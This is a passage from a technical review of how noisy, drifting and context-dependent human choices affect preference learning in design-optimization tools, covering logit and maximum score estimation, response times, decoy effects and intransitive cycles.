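The formula converts these figures to flip rates of about 18% and 14%. If the options had been exactly tied, the answers would have matched only half the time. The students may have still seen differences large enough to affect their choices, or they may have remembered some of their answers.

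Attema and colleagues also repeated a whole search for a balancing value. Across the students, the original and repeated values had rank correlations of 0.92 and 0.93 in the two parts of the experiment. Unreliable answers can therefore produce a fairly stable measurement, as the theory of independent errors predicts. The correlations somewhat overstate this stability, because both searches started from the same earlier answers by each student, which would make the results similar even if the last step were noisy.

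Some of the inconsistency comes from forcing people to choose. In *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026) had 360 people adjust either news summaries or the colours of photographs, and compared six ways for them to give feedback. When people had to rank several options without ties, they ticked "I don't know" more often than when ties were allowed. Aydogan and Gao's students couldn't declare a tie either, so a student who saw no difference between two gambles had to pick one anyway. If a tool accepted ties, that student's answer would be useful, since a tie suggests that the utility gap is close to zero.

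### Inconsistency in engineering design

Engineering researchers have long known that people give inconsistent answers, but their work is more useful for showing how this happens than for estimating how often answers flip. In *Preference consistency in multiattribute decision making*, Kulok and Lewis (2005) developed a consistency check for a method that infers how much someone values each attribute of a design from a series of simple preference statements. They demonstrated it on a product selection problem in which the decision maker's statements contradicted each other.

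Such a check can show that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one. In a circle of three answers, reversing any one makes the set consistent. If a tool asks the engineer to resolve the contradiction, the final answers will be consistent, but the engineer may have reversed a correct one.

In *Preference inconsistency in multidisciplinary design decision making*, MacDonald, Gonzalez and Papalambros (2009) draw on research in psychology and economics to argue that people often construct a preference when they have to make a decision, so different methods of asking can produce different results. Engineers commonly assume instead that product users already have preferences before anyone asks.

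One of their examples is the Kano method, which sorts product features by how satisfied people say they would be with and without each one. People find it easier to imagine being delighted by a feature than needing it, so their answers depend partly on which one the question asks them to imagine. Another example compares what people say about a "green" product with what they choose. Both examples involve product users, but an engineer choosing between unfamiliar designs may also construct preferences on the spot. Repeating a question in the same form would not reveal this, because the engineer might construct the same preference each time.

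### When the goal changes during the session

An engineer's answers may also change because their goal has changed. Suppose an engineer values each kilogram saved at €12 for the first half of a session, then learns that the bracket is for an aircraft and values it at €20. Both sets of answers could be perfectly accurate, but an observer who treats them as noisy answers from one utility function will estimate about €16, which is wrong for both halves of the session.

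Ou and colleagues point out that people may change their objective partway through an optimization, while the software generally assumes one fixed preference function. Such drift makes people's earlier answers misleading. Researchers often treat a reversed choice as noise without asking why the person reversed it.

Timing can help to separate noise from a drifting goal. Noise alone should make repeated answers disagree about as often after an hour as after five minutes, whereas a drifting goal should make disagreement increase with time and the reversals tend to go the same way. In Aydogan and Gao's experiment, 42% of the reversals were towards a higher value and the rest towards a lower one, which is about what noise would produce in a sample that small. Attema and colleagues found a slight tendency towards higher values the second time, but the evidence was clear only when the drugs' success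 rates were vague.

A change of goal is hard to detect from a single answer. Suppose an engineer has always preferred A to B and has a flip rate of 11%, and the observer thinks there is a 2% chance that a new goal has just reversed this preference. If the engineer now picks B, the chance of a new goal rises to only about 14%. A second independent pick of B raises it to 56%, and a third to 91%. Noise therefore makes drift harder to notice, even though the two have different causes.

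*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) considers a person whose preferences can switch, in the easier case where feedback is unambiguous. It proves that a system that never learns from feedback on its actions will, in the worst case, make mistakes in proportion to the length of the interaction. If the system updates after its first mistake following each switch, its mistakes are at most proportional to the number of switches. With a noisy designer, the system would need several answers to recognize each switch, so it would make more mistakes.

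A common remedy for drift is to give recent answers more weight. If each answer counts 10% less than the one after it, the observer never has the equivalent of more than about 19 equally weighted answers, however long the session lasts. For the engineer who values a kilogram at €12, 64 well-chosen answers gave a standard error of €0.50, so 19 would give about €0.92. Discounting by 5% instead would raise the equivalent number to 39 and reduce the standard error to €0.64, but the estimate would take about twice as long to catch up after a change. Constant drift therefore limits how precisely an observer can know the current goal, and asking more questions at the same pace doesn't remove that limit.

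What the tool shows also affects how quickly it detects drift. *PREFER* (2026) describes a system that summarizes product reviews and learns which aspects of a product each reader cares about. In a test with a simulated reader whose interest shifted gradually from one aspect to another, the system's estimates lagged behind the shift. A version that selected reviews with some randomness recovered better than one that didn't. A design tool could have the same problem if it inferred early on that an engineer didn't care about cost and stopped asking about it, because it then couldn't detect that cost had become important.

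*Time-Aware Latent Space Bayesian Optimization* (2026) addresses drifting goals in molecule design by including time in its model of the objective. The method performed well under simulated, smooth changes in the weights on several molecular properties. Handling sudden changes of goal and dealing better with stale data remain open problems. Such simulations can show whether software keeps up with a given rate of drift, but not how fast real designers' goals change.

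Answers can also change because the consequences of a design have changed, while the goal stays the same. If the price of aluminium rises during a session, an engineer may stop choosing aluminium brackets without caring any more about cost. An observer who still has the old prices would mistake this for a change in preferences. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) deals with a similar problem in robotics, where people's bodies gradually adapt to a robot's actions, so the same action has different effects later. Its method learns these effects separately from the person's preferences and gives recent data more weight when predicting the effects. In simulations, leaving out outcomes that mattered to the person sharply increased the error in the inferred preferences.

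The simplest way to deal with drift may be to let designers say when their preferences have changed. *ParetoChat* (2026) presents a tool designed for people who change their minds. Users can save designs, return to earlier ones and tell the tool in ordinary language to concentrate on a different objective. The tool then has to translate the request into mathematics, which can introduce errors. In one set of trials, the translation was unambiguous only after the user asked for "lexicographic optimization", the technical term for putting objectives in strict order of priority.

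## When the form of the noise is unknown

A model of noisy choice needs a curve that converts the utility gap between options into the probability of choosing each one. An observer sees only the choices, and most software assumes a logistic curve because it makes the mathematics easy. Using the wrong curve badly distorts some conclusions, though it has little effect on others.

For the three brackets from earlier, where A beats B and B beats C 73% of the time, logistic noise predicts that A beats C 88% of the time, and normal noise predicts 89%. The engineer would have to compare A with C about 4,000 times for that difference to reach two standard errors. The Cauchy distribution, a bell curve that produces far more extreme values, predicts 84%, and about 200 comparisons would be enough to distinguish it from logistic noise.

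The curve matters more when errors are rare. The next table shows the gap that corresponds to each error rate, measured in units of the gap between A and B.

| Worse design wins | Logistic noise | Normal noise | Cauchy noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 12% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 3.8 | 36 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 5.0 | 359 |

All three curves give the same ranking, because the design that wins more often always has the higher utility. But if the engineer picks the worse design once in a thousand questions, the utility gap could be 5, 7 or 359, depending on the curve. Measuring a large gap in small steps through intermediate designs avoids most of this uncertainty, since equal error rates mean equal gaps whatever the curve.

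### Noise that varies from question to question

Some comparisons are also noisier than others. Suppose the engineer picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 88% of the time. The log odds are about 1 and 2, so if both comparisons are equally noisy, the second utility gap is twice the first. But the same choices fit equal gaps if the comparison between A and B is twice as noisy, perhaps because their shapes are very different.

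Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite a study whose result depended on the assumed form of the noise. In 2000, Buschena and Zilberman compared theories of how people choose between gambles. The data supported theories that depart from expected utility when they assumed that every question was equally noisy, but none of those theories improved on expected utility when they let the noise vary. A design tool could make the same mistake by adding a quirk to an engineer's utility function to explain answers that were only noisier than the rest.

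The way an observer asks about preferences can also change the noise. In a choice task, people pick one of two options, and in a valuation task they state the number that would make the two equally good. Since 1971, experimenters have often found that people choose the safer of two gambles more often than their valuations imply. Many researchers concluded that people have no stable preferences to measure.

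O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, point out that stable preferences don't require the two methods to give equal percentages. The engineer who values a saved kilogram at €12, and whose log odds of accepting fall by 0.5 for each extra euro, accepts the lighter bracket 73% of the time when it costs €10 more. If the tool instead asks what a saved kilogram is worth, and the answers average €12 with normal errors, the stated value exceeds €10 in 98% of cases when the standard deviation is €1 and in 60% when it is €8. All three percentages are consistent with the same preference. With symmetric noise, stable preferences require only that one person's percentages for the two methods fall on the same side of 50%.

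O'Donoghue and colleagues applied tests based on this reasoning to 323 experiments from earlier studies and 424 from two recent papers. About 70–80% showed the usual excess of safe choices. Yet even under strong assumptions about noise and about differences between people, only 20% of the earlier experiments and 12% of the recent ones departed from stable preferences by more than chance would explain.

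O'Donoghue and colleagues got a different result when they used more of the information in the recent data. They linked each person's choices to that person's valuations and assumed that tastes and noise both follow normal distributions. They then rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of data. Choices were more cautious than valuations in about half the groups and less cautious in the other half. They acknowledge that a rejection could mean either that preferences really differ between the two methods or that an assumption about the noise is wrong.

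### When the noise could take any form

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that if the noise can have any shape with an average of zero, we can't infer anything about preferences from choice frequencies, not even which of two designs someone prefers. Suppose an engineer picks A over B 60% of the time. A's utility might be higher by 1 on those occasions, and B's higher by 2 on the rest. B's utility is then higher by 0.2 on average, even though the engineer picks A more often.

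In their example, a person chooses between a gamble that pays 20 with a 5% chance and a sure payment of 1. The person values a sum of money x at x^α, where α varies evenly between 0.4 and 1.4 from one occasion to the next. They take the gamble whenever α is above 1, which is 40% of the time. But when they prefer the gamble, they can prefer it strongly, so its utility averaged over all occasions is about 0.05 higher than that of the sure payment. An analyst who assumed symmetric noise would conclude that the person prefers the sure payment.

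It is debatable whether that conclusion would be wrong. For each α there is a sure sum that the person likes exactly as much as the gamble. These sums average about 0.88, which is less than the sure payment of 1, so an average taken in money favours the sure payment. When tastes vary, average utility depends on how the analyst scales the utilities of different tastes, and the person's choices don't determine that scale. An observer can avoid the problem by defining the better design as the one the designer picks more than half the time.

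### Counting correct predictions

That definition is enough to estimate the weights in a utility function. In 1975 the economist Charles Manski proposed a method, called maximum score, that assumes only that the noise has a median of zero in every question. The designer is then more likely than not to pick the better design. The noise can have any shape consistent with this, and it can be larger in some questions than in others. The method works as follows:

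1. For each question, write down how the two designs differ on each attribute, such as mass and cost.
2. Take a candidate set of weights and use it to predict each pick, always choosing the design with the higher weighted sum.
3. Count how many predictions match the designer's picks.
4. Repeat for other weights, and keep those with the highest count.

Suppose a tool makes six offers to save a kilogram.

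| Extra cost | €6 | €9 | €10 | €11 | €14 | €17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer's answer | Accept | Accept | Refuse | Accept | Refuse | Refuse |

Any value between €11 and €14 for a kilogram, such as €12, correctly predicts every answer except the refusal at €10. Any value between €9 and €10 also gets five right, and values outside these ranges get at most four. The number of correct predictions changes in jumps, so many values tie for the best score, and only more answers can narrow them down.

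Like the logit model, maximum score identifies the ratios of the weights but not their overall scale. It also doesn't estimate how often the engineer will err, which the logit model does. If the designs have no measured attributes and each has a separate utility, maximum score recovers only their ranking.

The questions also must vary enough that different weights predict different picks. If the tool only offers a saved kilogram at €10 or €14, the observer can never narrow the value to less than the range between them. A logit model would give a single figure by assuming how the probability changes between those two prices.

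A few strange answers do little harm to a maximum score estimate. A misclick on an easy question can badly distort a logit estimate, but it lowers the maximum score by only one point, the same as any other failed prediction.

### Why maximum score is slow

The error of a typical estimate shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2), where n is the number of answers, so cutting the error to a tenth takes 100 times as many answers. Jeankyung Kim and David Pollard proved in 1990 that the error of the maximum score estimator shrinks only as n^(−1/3), so the same reduction takes 1,000 times as many.

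The reason is that few answers help to separate two similar candidates. Suppose one candidate value for a kilogram is correct and another is too high by a small amount δ. Their predictions differ only when the price falls between them, which happens in a share of questions proportional to δ. The engineer is nearly indifferent in those questions, so the correct value's prediction is right only slightly more than half the time, by a margin also proportional to δ. Its expected lead in correct predictions, as a share of all answers, is therefore proportional to δ². Chance variation in those answers changes the lead by an amount proportional to √(δ/n). The observer can tell the candidates apart only when δ² is larger than √(δ/n), so δ must be larger than about n^(−1/3).

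The uncertainty of a maximum score estimate is also harder to measure. Statisticians often use the bootstrap, repeating the estimation on random resamples of the answers to see how much the results vary. The standard bootstrap gives wrong results for maximum score, even with unlimited data. Cattaneo, Jansson and Nagasawa (2017), in *Bootstrap-Based Inference for Cube Root Consistent Estimators*, trace the failure to the shape of the resampled score near its peak. They correct it by substituting a smooth curve and estimating how sharply it should bend.

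Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Root-n Asymptotically Normal Maximum Score Estimation*, work out when an observer can have the usual n^(−1/2) rate without knowing the noise distribution. They replace the count of correct predictions with a smooth score. One version of this score is the one that ordinary logit estimation already maximizes, so their theorem also shows when the logit model finds the right trade-offs despite having the wrong noise curve. Besides some technical requirements, there are three conditions:

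- The questions are varied enough that any two different trade-offs predict different picks in some of them.
- The probability of a pick depends on the attributes only through the utility gap, and it is above one half whenever the gap is positive.
- Among questions with the same utility gap, the average of any other weighted sum of the attribute differences is proportional to that gap.

The condition on probabilities is less general than Manski's, because it doesn't allow the noise to depend on, for example, how different two brackets look. The condition on averages concerns the questions rather than the engineer, and it holds when the attribute differences follow a multivariate normal, t or Laplace distribution centred on zero. A tool that generates its own designs could therefore satisfy it by drawing pairs at random from such a distribution. A tool that selects each question to be as informative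 as possible would usually violate it.

Liu and colleagues tested the method in simulations with two equally important attributes. They measured error as the angle between the true and estimated weights. The results below are for normally distributed attributes.

| Answers | Typical error, maximum score | Typical error, smooth logistic score |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 21° | 12° |
| 1,000 | 14° | 6° |

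An error of 14° makes the ratio of the two weights about 40% too low or 66% too high, while an error of 6° makes it about 20% too low or too high. The simulations confirm the rate, but their noise was logistic, which is the shape the logistic score assumes, so they don't test how well the score works when the noise has another shape.

### What response times add

People usually answer easy questions faster than hard ones. Psychologists have found this even when people are only asked which of two numbers is larger, and it also holds for matters of taste. A quick answer therefore tends to indicate a large difference in utility between the options, and software can easily record the time of each answer.

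Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that times can reveal a preference even when the noise could have any shape. They assume that whenever the engineer answers, the time taken depends on how far apart the two designs seem at that moment, and that a larger difference always means a faster answer. Let p be the probability of picking A over B, and let F_A(t) and F_B(t) be the shares of A picks and B picks that the engineer makes within t seconds. If

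p F_A(t) ≥ (1 − p) F_B(t) for every t,

then A's utility is at least as high as B's. In other words, A must have at least as many picks as B by every possible deadline.

Asymmetric noise can mislead an observer who sees only choices if B wins rarely but by a large margin. Under the theorem's assumption, such wins would be quick, so B would be ahead among the choices made by the short deadlines. If B is never ahead, the noise cannot be hiding a preference for B. In the table, two engineers each answer the same question 100 times and pick A 60 times.

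| Picks made within | 2 seconds | 5 seconds | 10 seconds | Any time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First engineer, A | 15 | 35 | 50 | 60 |
| First engineer, B | 5 | 18 | 30 | 40 |
| Second engineer, A | 5 | 20 | 45 | 60 |
| Second engineer, B | 20 | 32 | 38 | 40 |

Setting aside sampling error, the first engineer prefers A. The theorem does not determine which option the second engineer prefers, because the quick picks of B might reflect a strong preference on some occasions. It also does not determine the preference between the sure payment and the gamble that pays 20, because the quickest choices would all favour the gamble while the sure payment is chosen more often overall.

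If the noise is symmetric, as in the logit and normal models, the test always finds the right design given unlimited data, so an observer who believes in the logit model loses nothing in the long run by using it. For logit and normal noise, the test also works when response times vary independently, for example because of a slow mouse. But it requires many answers to the same question, and an engineer who remembers an earlier answer may repeat it quickly whatever the gap in utility.

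With stronger assumptions, times can also replace knowledge of the noise curve. Suppose the curve is symmetric and the same for every pair, but otherwise unknown. A beats C 88% of the time, B beats C 73% of the time, and the engineer has never compared A with B. Choices alone show that A is better than B, but they don't show how often it would win. The observer can work this out in two steps:

1. Among the picks of B over C, find the time that a share 1/(2 × 0.73), or 68%, of them beat. This is how long the engineer takes when the gap at that moment equals the true gap between B and C.
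2. Find the share of A's wins over C that were faster than this, and multiply it by 88%.

If 83% of A's wins were faster, A should beat B 73% of the time, as the logit model predicts. If only 70% were faster, A should beat B 62% of the time. The observer could check the prediction by asking the engineer to compare A and B.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues have a similar result for symmetric noise whose shape differs between pairs. If someone chooses A over B slowly and A over C quickly, then B is better than C for that person. The observer has to compare speeds using a particular percentile of the decision times for each pair, and that percentile depends on how often the person chooses A. Average times can give the wrong answer. In 2018, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues knew of no study that had used this percentile on data.

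### The drift-diffusion model

Most practical methods use a more specific account of how people decide. In the drift-diffusion model, a person comparing two designs accumulates evidence until it reaches a threshold. The evidence starts at zero and drifts towards the better design at a rate equal to the utility gap u, with random fluctuations along the way. The person picks the first design if the total reaches a and the second if it reaches −a. The model gives

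P(first design) = 1/(1 + e^(−2au)), and

average decision time = (a/u) × tanh(au),

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. For an exact tie, the average time is a².

The probability follows the logit model with β = 2a. Choice precision then measures caution, since an engineer with a higher threshold takes longer and makes fewer errors. If the first design counts as 1 and the second as −1, the average choice divided by the average decision time is u/a. The log odds of choosing the first design are 2au. An observer who has both values can solve for u and a, separating the utility gap from the engineer's caution.

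One ambiguity of scale remains because the model sets the size of the random fluctuations to 1. If an engineer cared twice as much, but their evidence were twice as noisy and their threshold twice as high, they would give the same answers at the same speed.

Decision times are most useful when the gap is large. Once the designer picks the better design nearly every time, choices hardly change as the gap grows, but decision times keep falling. The next table sets the threshold so that a tie takes four seconds on average. The last two columns show how many answers an observer needs to measure the gap with a standard error of 10%, if the model is exactly right.

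| β × gap | Better design wins | Average decision time | Answers needed, choices only | Answers needed, choices and times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 3.9 s | 1,700 | 1,600 |
| 1 | 73% | 3.7 s | 510 | 430 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 2.8 s | 230 | 100 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 1.6 s | 600 | 41 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.8 s | 22,000 | 20 |

Response times therefore help a lot with the clear preferences that choices measure badly, but little with the nearly tied designs that a good tool shows towards the end of a session. They also don't correct for pairs that are easy to compare for some reason other than a large gap in utility, such as two brackets that are identical except for ten grams of weight.

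The basic model also predicts that errors take as long on average as correct answers, but errors tend to be slower in many experiments and faster in some difficult tasks. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, consider a common extension that allows for fast errors by starting the evidence at a random point instead of zero. The full formulas become unwieldy, but they prove that the average choice divided by the average time still equals u/a, so an observer can use this ratio without knowing how the starting points vary.

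### Gains in simulations and with real people

Several groups have turned the ratio into estimators. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, calculate it for each question and fit attribute weights to the results by linear regression. They fitted the drift-diffusion model to each participant in three datasets of real choices and response times, then tested the method on new answers simulated from the fitted models. For the same total answering time, using decision times with choices was consistently better at finding the best option than using choices alone. The results were similar whether or not the method was given the share of each response time spent reading the question.

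That method needs several answers to the same question to calculate an average time, but most large datasets contain each question only once. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, instead predict the average time from the attributes of the options. They designed their estimator so that small errors in this prediction have very little effect on the estimated utilities. For linear utility functions, they prove that the estimation error grows exponentially with the size of the utilities when only choices are used, and much more slowly when response times are included. In their test on pairs of AI-generated images, a program supplied both the choices and the times.

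The simulated people in these tests followed the drift-diffusion model that the estimators assume, so the gains are probably close to the best possible. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) makes a weaker assumption. It uses only the order of response times within a group of similar questions, such as those one person answered, and treats faster answers as stronger preferences. With simulated times, it matched the Bradley–Terry model's performance using 61–83% as much data.

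Some evidence also comes from an experiment by Echenique and colleagues, in which people chose between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones. They fitted the model to 100 choices per person and predicted another 40, with an average error rate of 6%. Including response times improved the predictions and changed the conclusion about what people wanted, making them appear more patient than their choices alone suggested.

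Response times may be especially useful when a log mixes several people's answers. Suppose nine engineers prefer A to B by 1 and a tenth prefers B by 20, all with β = 1. On average the group prefers B by 1.1, but the engineers choose A 66% of the time, because the tenth can only pick B each time, however strong the preference. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) presents an estimator that recovers the average preference of such a group from anonymous choices and times. It assumes a single threshold for everyone, which it estimates from the data. If thresholds differ, a hasty engineer could appear to have a strong preference.

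A related problem is adapting to a new person from a handful of answers. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that a system that learns from examples in its input, without retraining, cannot always do this from choices alone. It can if it is also given response times, provided that people follow the drift-diffusion model.

Recorded times can also be a poor measure of preference strength. Kaufmann and colleagues tried their method on a dataset in which 227 online workers compared pairs of texts. It performed poorly, even though they compared times only within the same worker and among texts of similar length. This was probably because the workers also had to rate the strength of each preference and justify it, so the recorded time covered much more than the choice. The method worked when Kaufmann and colleagues instead measured strength by how many of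 four workers agreed, with accuracy on a separate benchmark 3 percentage points higher than the Bradley–Terry model's.

Distraction causes similar errors. An engineer who takes a phone call halfway through an easy question will seem to have found it hard. Li, Zhang and colleagues suggest using eye-tracking to filter out such answers.

Reading time may be a bigger problem in design work, where a single question can involve two drawings and a page of figures. For two pairs of brackets in the table, β times the gap is 5 and 10, and the average decision times are 1.6 and 0.8 seconds. If reading the drawings takes another 20 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 5 seconds, the observer would need about 300 answers on each pair before the difference in average times reached two standard errors. Comparing error counts instead would take about 600, so using the times would only halve the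 number of answers needed.

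## Choices that depend on context and attention

Under Luce's rule, which extends the logit model to longer menus, an engineer's odds of picking bracket A over B don't depend on whether C is also available. Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives. It lets an observer combine answers from different menus, but it fails when two of the options are nearly the same.

### Near-copies

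Bierlaire's *Nested logit models* presents the standard example. A traveller can go by car or by bus, and both take equally long, so the logit model gives each a probability of one half. If some buses are red and others blue, but they are otherwise identical, the model treats them as separate options and gives the car, the red bus and the blue bus one third each. It therefore implausibly predicts that painting some of the buses would make a third of drivers switch to the bus.

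The same thing can happen on a designer's screen. Suppose an engineer picks a steel bracket and an aluminium one equally often, and the tool then adds a copy of the steel bracket in a different coating colour. An engineer who doesn't care about the colour will still pick aluminium half the time and each steel bracket a quarter of the time. An observer who fits the logit model to these picks gets log odds of ln 2, or 0.69, for aluminium over either steel bracket, although the engineer likes all three equally. An evolutionary search tends to fill the screen with variants of its best designs, so the observer would underrate the kinds of design that appear most often.

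The usual fix is to group near-copies into a nest with positively correlated random terms. If steel looks good to the engineer today, the random terms for both steel brackets rise, and the two compete mainly with each other. This is still a random-utility model, but the observer has to know or estimate which designs belong in the same nest.

The similarity effect is psychologists' name for the tendency of a new option to take a larger share of choices from the options it resembles than from the others. Similarity also matters when people see only two options at a time. In 1971 David Rumelhart and James Greeno asked 234 students which of two celebrities they would rather talk to for an hour, with the pairs drawn from nine politicians, athletes and film stars. Luce's rule fitted the choices poorly, and a model that allowed for similarity fitted them better.

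### Decoys and middle options

Grouping near-copies cannot explain every context effect. In any random-utility model, an option is chosen when its total utility is the highest, so adding a competitor can lower the probability that it is chosen but never raise it. This condition, called regularity, was one of the few that experiments had not contradicted by the late 1970s.

Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, found a simple way to violate it. They asked 153 business students to choose between products in six categories, from cars to beers, with each product described by two attributes. Some menus included a decoy that was clearly worse than one product (the target) but not clearly worse than its competitor. If the products were brackets, for example, the target might weigh 1.0 kilograms and cost €30, the competitor 1.4 kilograms and €22, and the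 decoy 1.1 kilograms and €31. Almost nobody picks such a decoy, but adding one can increase the target's share, which is called the attraction effect. In the study, car A's share against car B rose from 44% to 66%.

The log odds change from −0.24 to 0.66. If an engineer's log odds change by 0.5 per euro, an observer would mistake a shift of that size for a price cut of about €1.80. The effect was much weaker when 93 of the students chose again two weeks later without the decoys. The target's share was 56% with a decoy and 53% without one. Huber and colleagues suggest that students repeated their earlier choices.

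In *Choice Based on Reasons*, Simonson (1989) found that brands also tended to gain share when a new option made them the middle one. He had predicted this, arguing that people who are unsure which attribute matters more look for a choice they can justify, and that a compromise is easy to justify. In a 1992 experiment, Simonson and Amos Tversky offered people two Minolta cameras, priced at about $170 and $240, and each got half the choices. When they added a third camera at about $470, 57% chose the middle one and 22% the cheapest. Under the logit model, the two original cameras would have kept equal shares of about 40% each.

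Simonson also found that both effects tended to be stronger among people who expected to justify their decisions to others. Engineers usually have to justify theirs, so they may be more prone to these effects than someone choosing a camera for themselves.

However, the attraction effect often fails to appear outside simple tables of numbers. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) ran 19 studies in which people could see, taste or recognize at least one of the attributes. The decoys included bruised apples, diluted Kool-Aid and a hotel room with plainer decor at the same price. None of the studies showed an attraction effect. The only clear change was in the opposite direction, with a decoy reducing the share of a bottled water from 70% to 52%.

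They then tested whether the numbers were responsible. People chose between a safe gamble and a risky one, with or without a decoy that was worse than the risky gamble. Some people saw the probability of winning as a number, and others saw it as the shaded part of a wheel.

| Participants | Probability shown as | Chose risky gamble, no decoy | Chose risky gamble, decoy present |
|---|---|---|---|
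| 507 | Number | 14% | 28% |
| 507 | Wheel | 24% | 26% |
| 791 | Number | 21% | 37% |
| 791 | Wheel | 34% | 35% |

In a third study, people estimated the probabilities from the pictures almost perfectly and the decoy still had no effect, so the people who saw wheels weren't just misreading them. Even without a decoy, people chose the risky gamble more often when its probability was shown as a picture.

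In *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, Yang and Lynn (2014) tried 91 times to produce the attraction effect and got a reliable effect only 11 times. Simonson replied in *Vices and virtues of misguided replications* that nobody should expect a decoy to work when people have stronger reasons for their choice or don't notice that the decoy is inferior. Later work supports a middle position. According to *Factors that promote the repulsion effect in preferential choice*, the attraction effect is fairly robust with numerical attributes, usually weaker with pictures, and sometimes reversed. Context effects in general also appear in field data, and *Pairwise Attribute Normalization* (Landry and Webb, 2019) cites several examples.

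Design software usually shows mass, cost and stress as numbers, the format in which decoys work best. Asking for more answers only makes the observer more certain of two different percentages, one with the decoy and one without. The observer still needs some other reason to treat one of them as the engineer's real preference. A tool can avoid the problem by showing two designs at a time. This loses little, because letting people pick the best of several designs doesn't improve the rate at which the error shrinks.

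### Preferences that run in a circle

Asking people to choose between pairs of options does not guarantee that their answers fit a utility function. In 1969 Tversky published an experiment with five gambles, ranging from a 7-in-24 chance of $5.00 to an 11-in-24 chance of $4.00. Each step added 1/24 to the chance of winning and took 25 cents off the prize. He showed the chances as sectors of a wheel, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to pay out. Eight students, whom he selected from 18 after a trial session, judged every pair 20 times. Most of them tended to choose the bigger prize when the gambles were neighbours and the better chance when the gambles were far apart. Their majority choices therefore formed a cycle, which no utility function can fit.

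Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober replied in 2011 that a person's most frequent choices can form a cycle even if their preferences never do. Suppose an engineer ranks three brackets A, B, C on a third of days, B, C, A on another third, and C, A, B on the rest. Each ranking is consistent, but the engineer picks A over B on two thirds of days, B over C on two thirds, and C over A on two thirds.

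There is a simple test for whether varying rankings could explain a set of choices. Any ranking of three designs agrees with at least one and at most two of the statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A". If an engineer's choices always follow some ranking, then on average

1 ≤ P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2.

Regenwetter and colleagues found that, after accounting for sampling error, most data from experiments like Tversky's satisfy such limits. The people in these experiments may therefore have had consistent but changeable preferences.

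This only partly helps an observer, who must now recover a distribution of rankings, which even unlimited data on choice frequencies may not determine. The test is also easy to pass. Si (2026) calculates in *Is Complexity the Problem?* that about two thirds of all possible combinations of three choice probabilities pass it. But some plausible patterns fail. If an engineer picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C only 60% of the time, the sum is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 2.2. No mixture of rankings can produce that pattern, but it would make sense if A and C were unusually hard to compare.

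### A separate precision for every pair

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, works out what happens when people pay more attention to some comparisons than to others. The log odds for a pair of designs are

log odds of A over B = η_AB + β_AB(u_A − u_B).

Here the utilities are those the engineer would assign after considering everything relevant. The choice precision β_AB now varies from pair to pair, and it is low when the difference between the two designs is hard to see. The default η_AB is a tendency to pick one design regardless of the utilities, for example because it is on the left or looks familiar.

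This formula is based on rational inattention, a theory that the economist Christopher Sims developed in the early 2000s. In this theory, people weigh the benefit of learning more about their options against the effort. The standard version measures effort by mutual information, which also measures how much an observer learns from an answer. If each unit of information takes κ effort, the best policy produces logit choices with a precision of 1/κ, plus a default that reflects how often the person picks each option overall. Xing uses the theory to motivate the formula, not to prove it, so the defaults can also include plain habits.

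A single utility scale can represent such choices only if the log odds sum to zero around every circle of designs. The condition is necessary because

(u_A − u_B) + (u_B − u_C) + (u_C − u_A) = 0.

This condition is also sufficient. If the log odds around every circle of comparisons sum to zero, the observer can set one design's utility to zero and find any other's by adding log odds along a chain of comparisons, since every chain to the same design gives the same answer. Equal attention to all pairs meets the condition because it only changes the scale of the utilities, but unequal attention generally violates it.

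Some defaults pass the test but still bias the estimated utilities. Suppose the engineer gives each design a bonus b for looking familiar, so that η_AB = b_A − b_B. If attention is equal, the bonuses cancel around every circle and a single scale fits perfectly, but it measures βu + b instead of βu. A familiar design can then score higher than a better one, and the mistake can't be detected from the choices.

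### How correct majorities can produce a wrong ranking

When the test fails, software can still fit a Bradley–Terry model, but Xing shows that the result can be badly wrong. Suppose A, B and C have utilities of 2, 1 and 0 and there are no defaults. The engineer's precision is 0.4 for A against B, 0.2 for A against C, and 2 for B against C. Perhaps B and C are easier to compare because they come from the same supplier, with drawings in the same format, while A comes from a different supplier and its drawings use another format. The tool presents each pair equally often, an unlimited number of times.

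| Pair | Real log odds | Real choices | Choices in the fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A over C | 0.4 | 60% | 73% |
| B over C | 2.0 | 88% | 75% |

The better bracket wins a majority of choices in every pair, but the best-fitting utilities are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so the model wrongly ranks B above A. No single utility scale can reproduce these choices, because the log odds from A to B to C and back to A sum to 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2 rather than 0.

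When log odds are small and the tool asks about all pairs equally often, a bracket's fitted utility is approximately the sum of its log odds against the others, divided by the number of brackets. That gives A (0.4 + 0.4)/3, or 0.27, and B (−0.4 + 2.0)/3, or 0.53, which reverses their order. B ranks higher because it beats C easily while A beats C only narrowly, even though the gap between A and C is the largest of the three.

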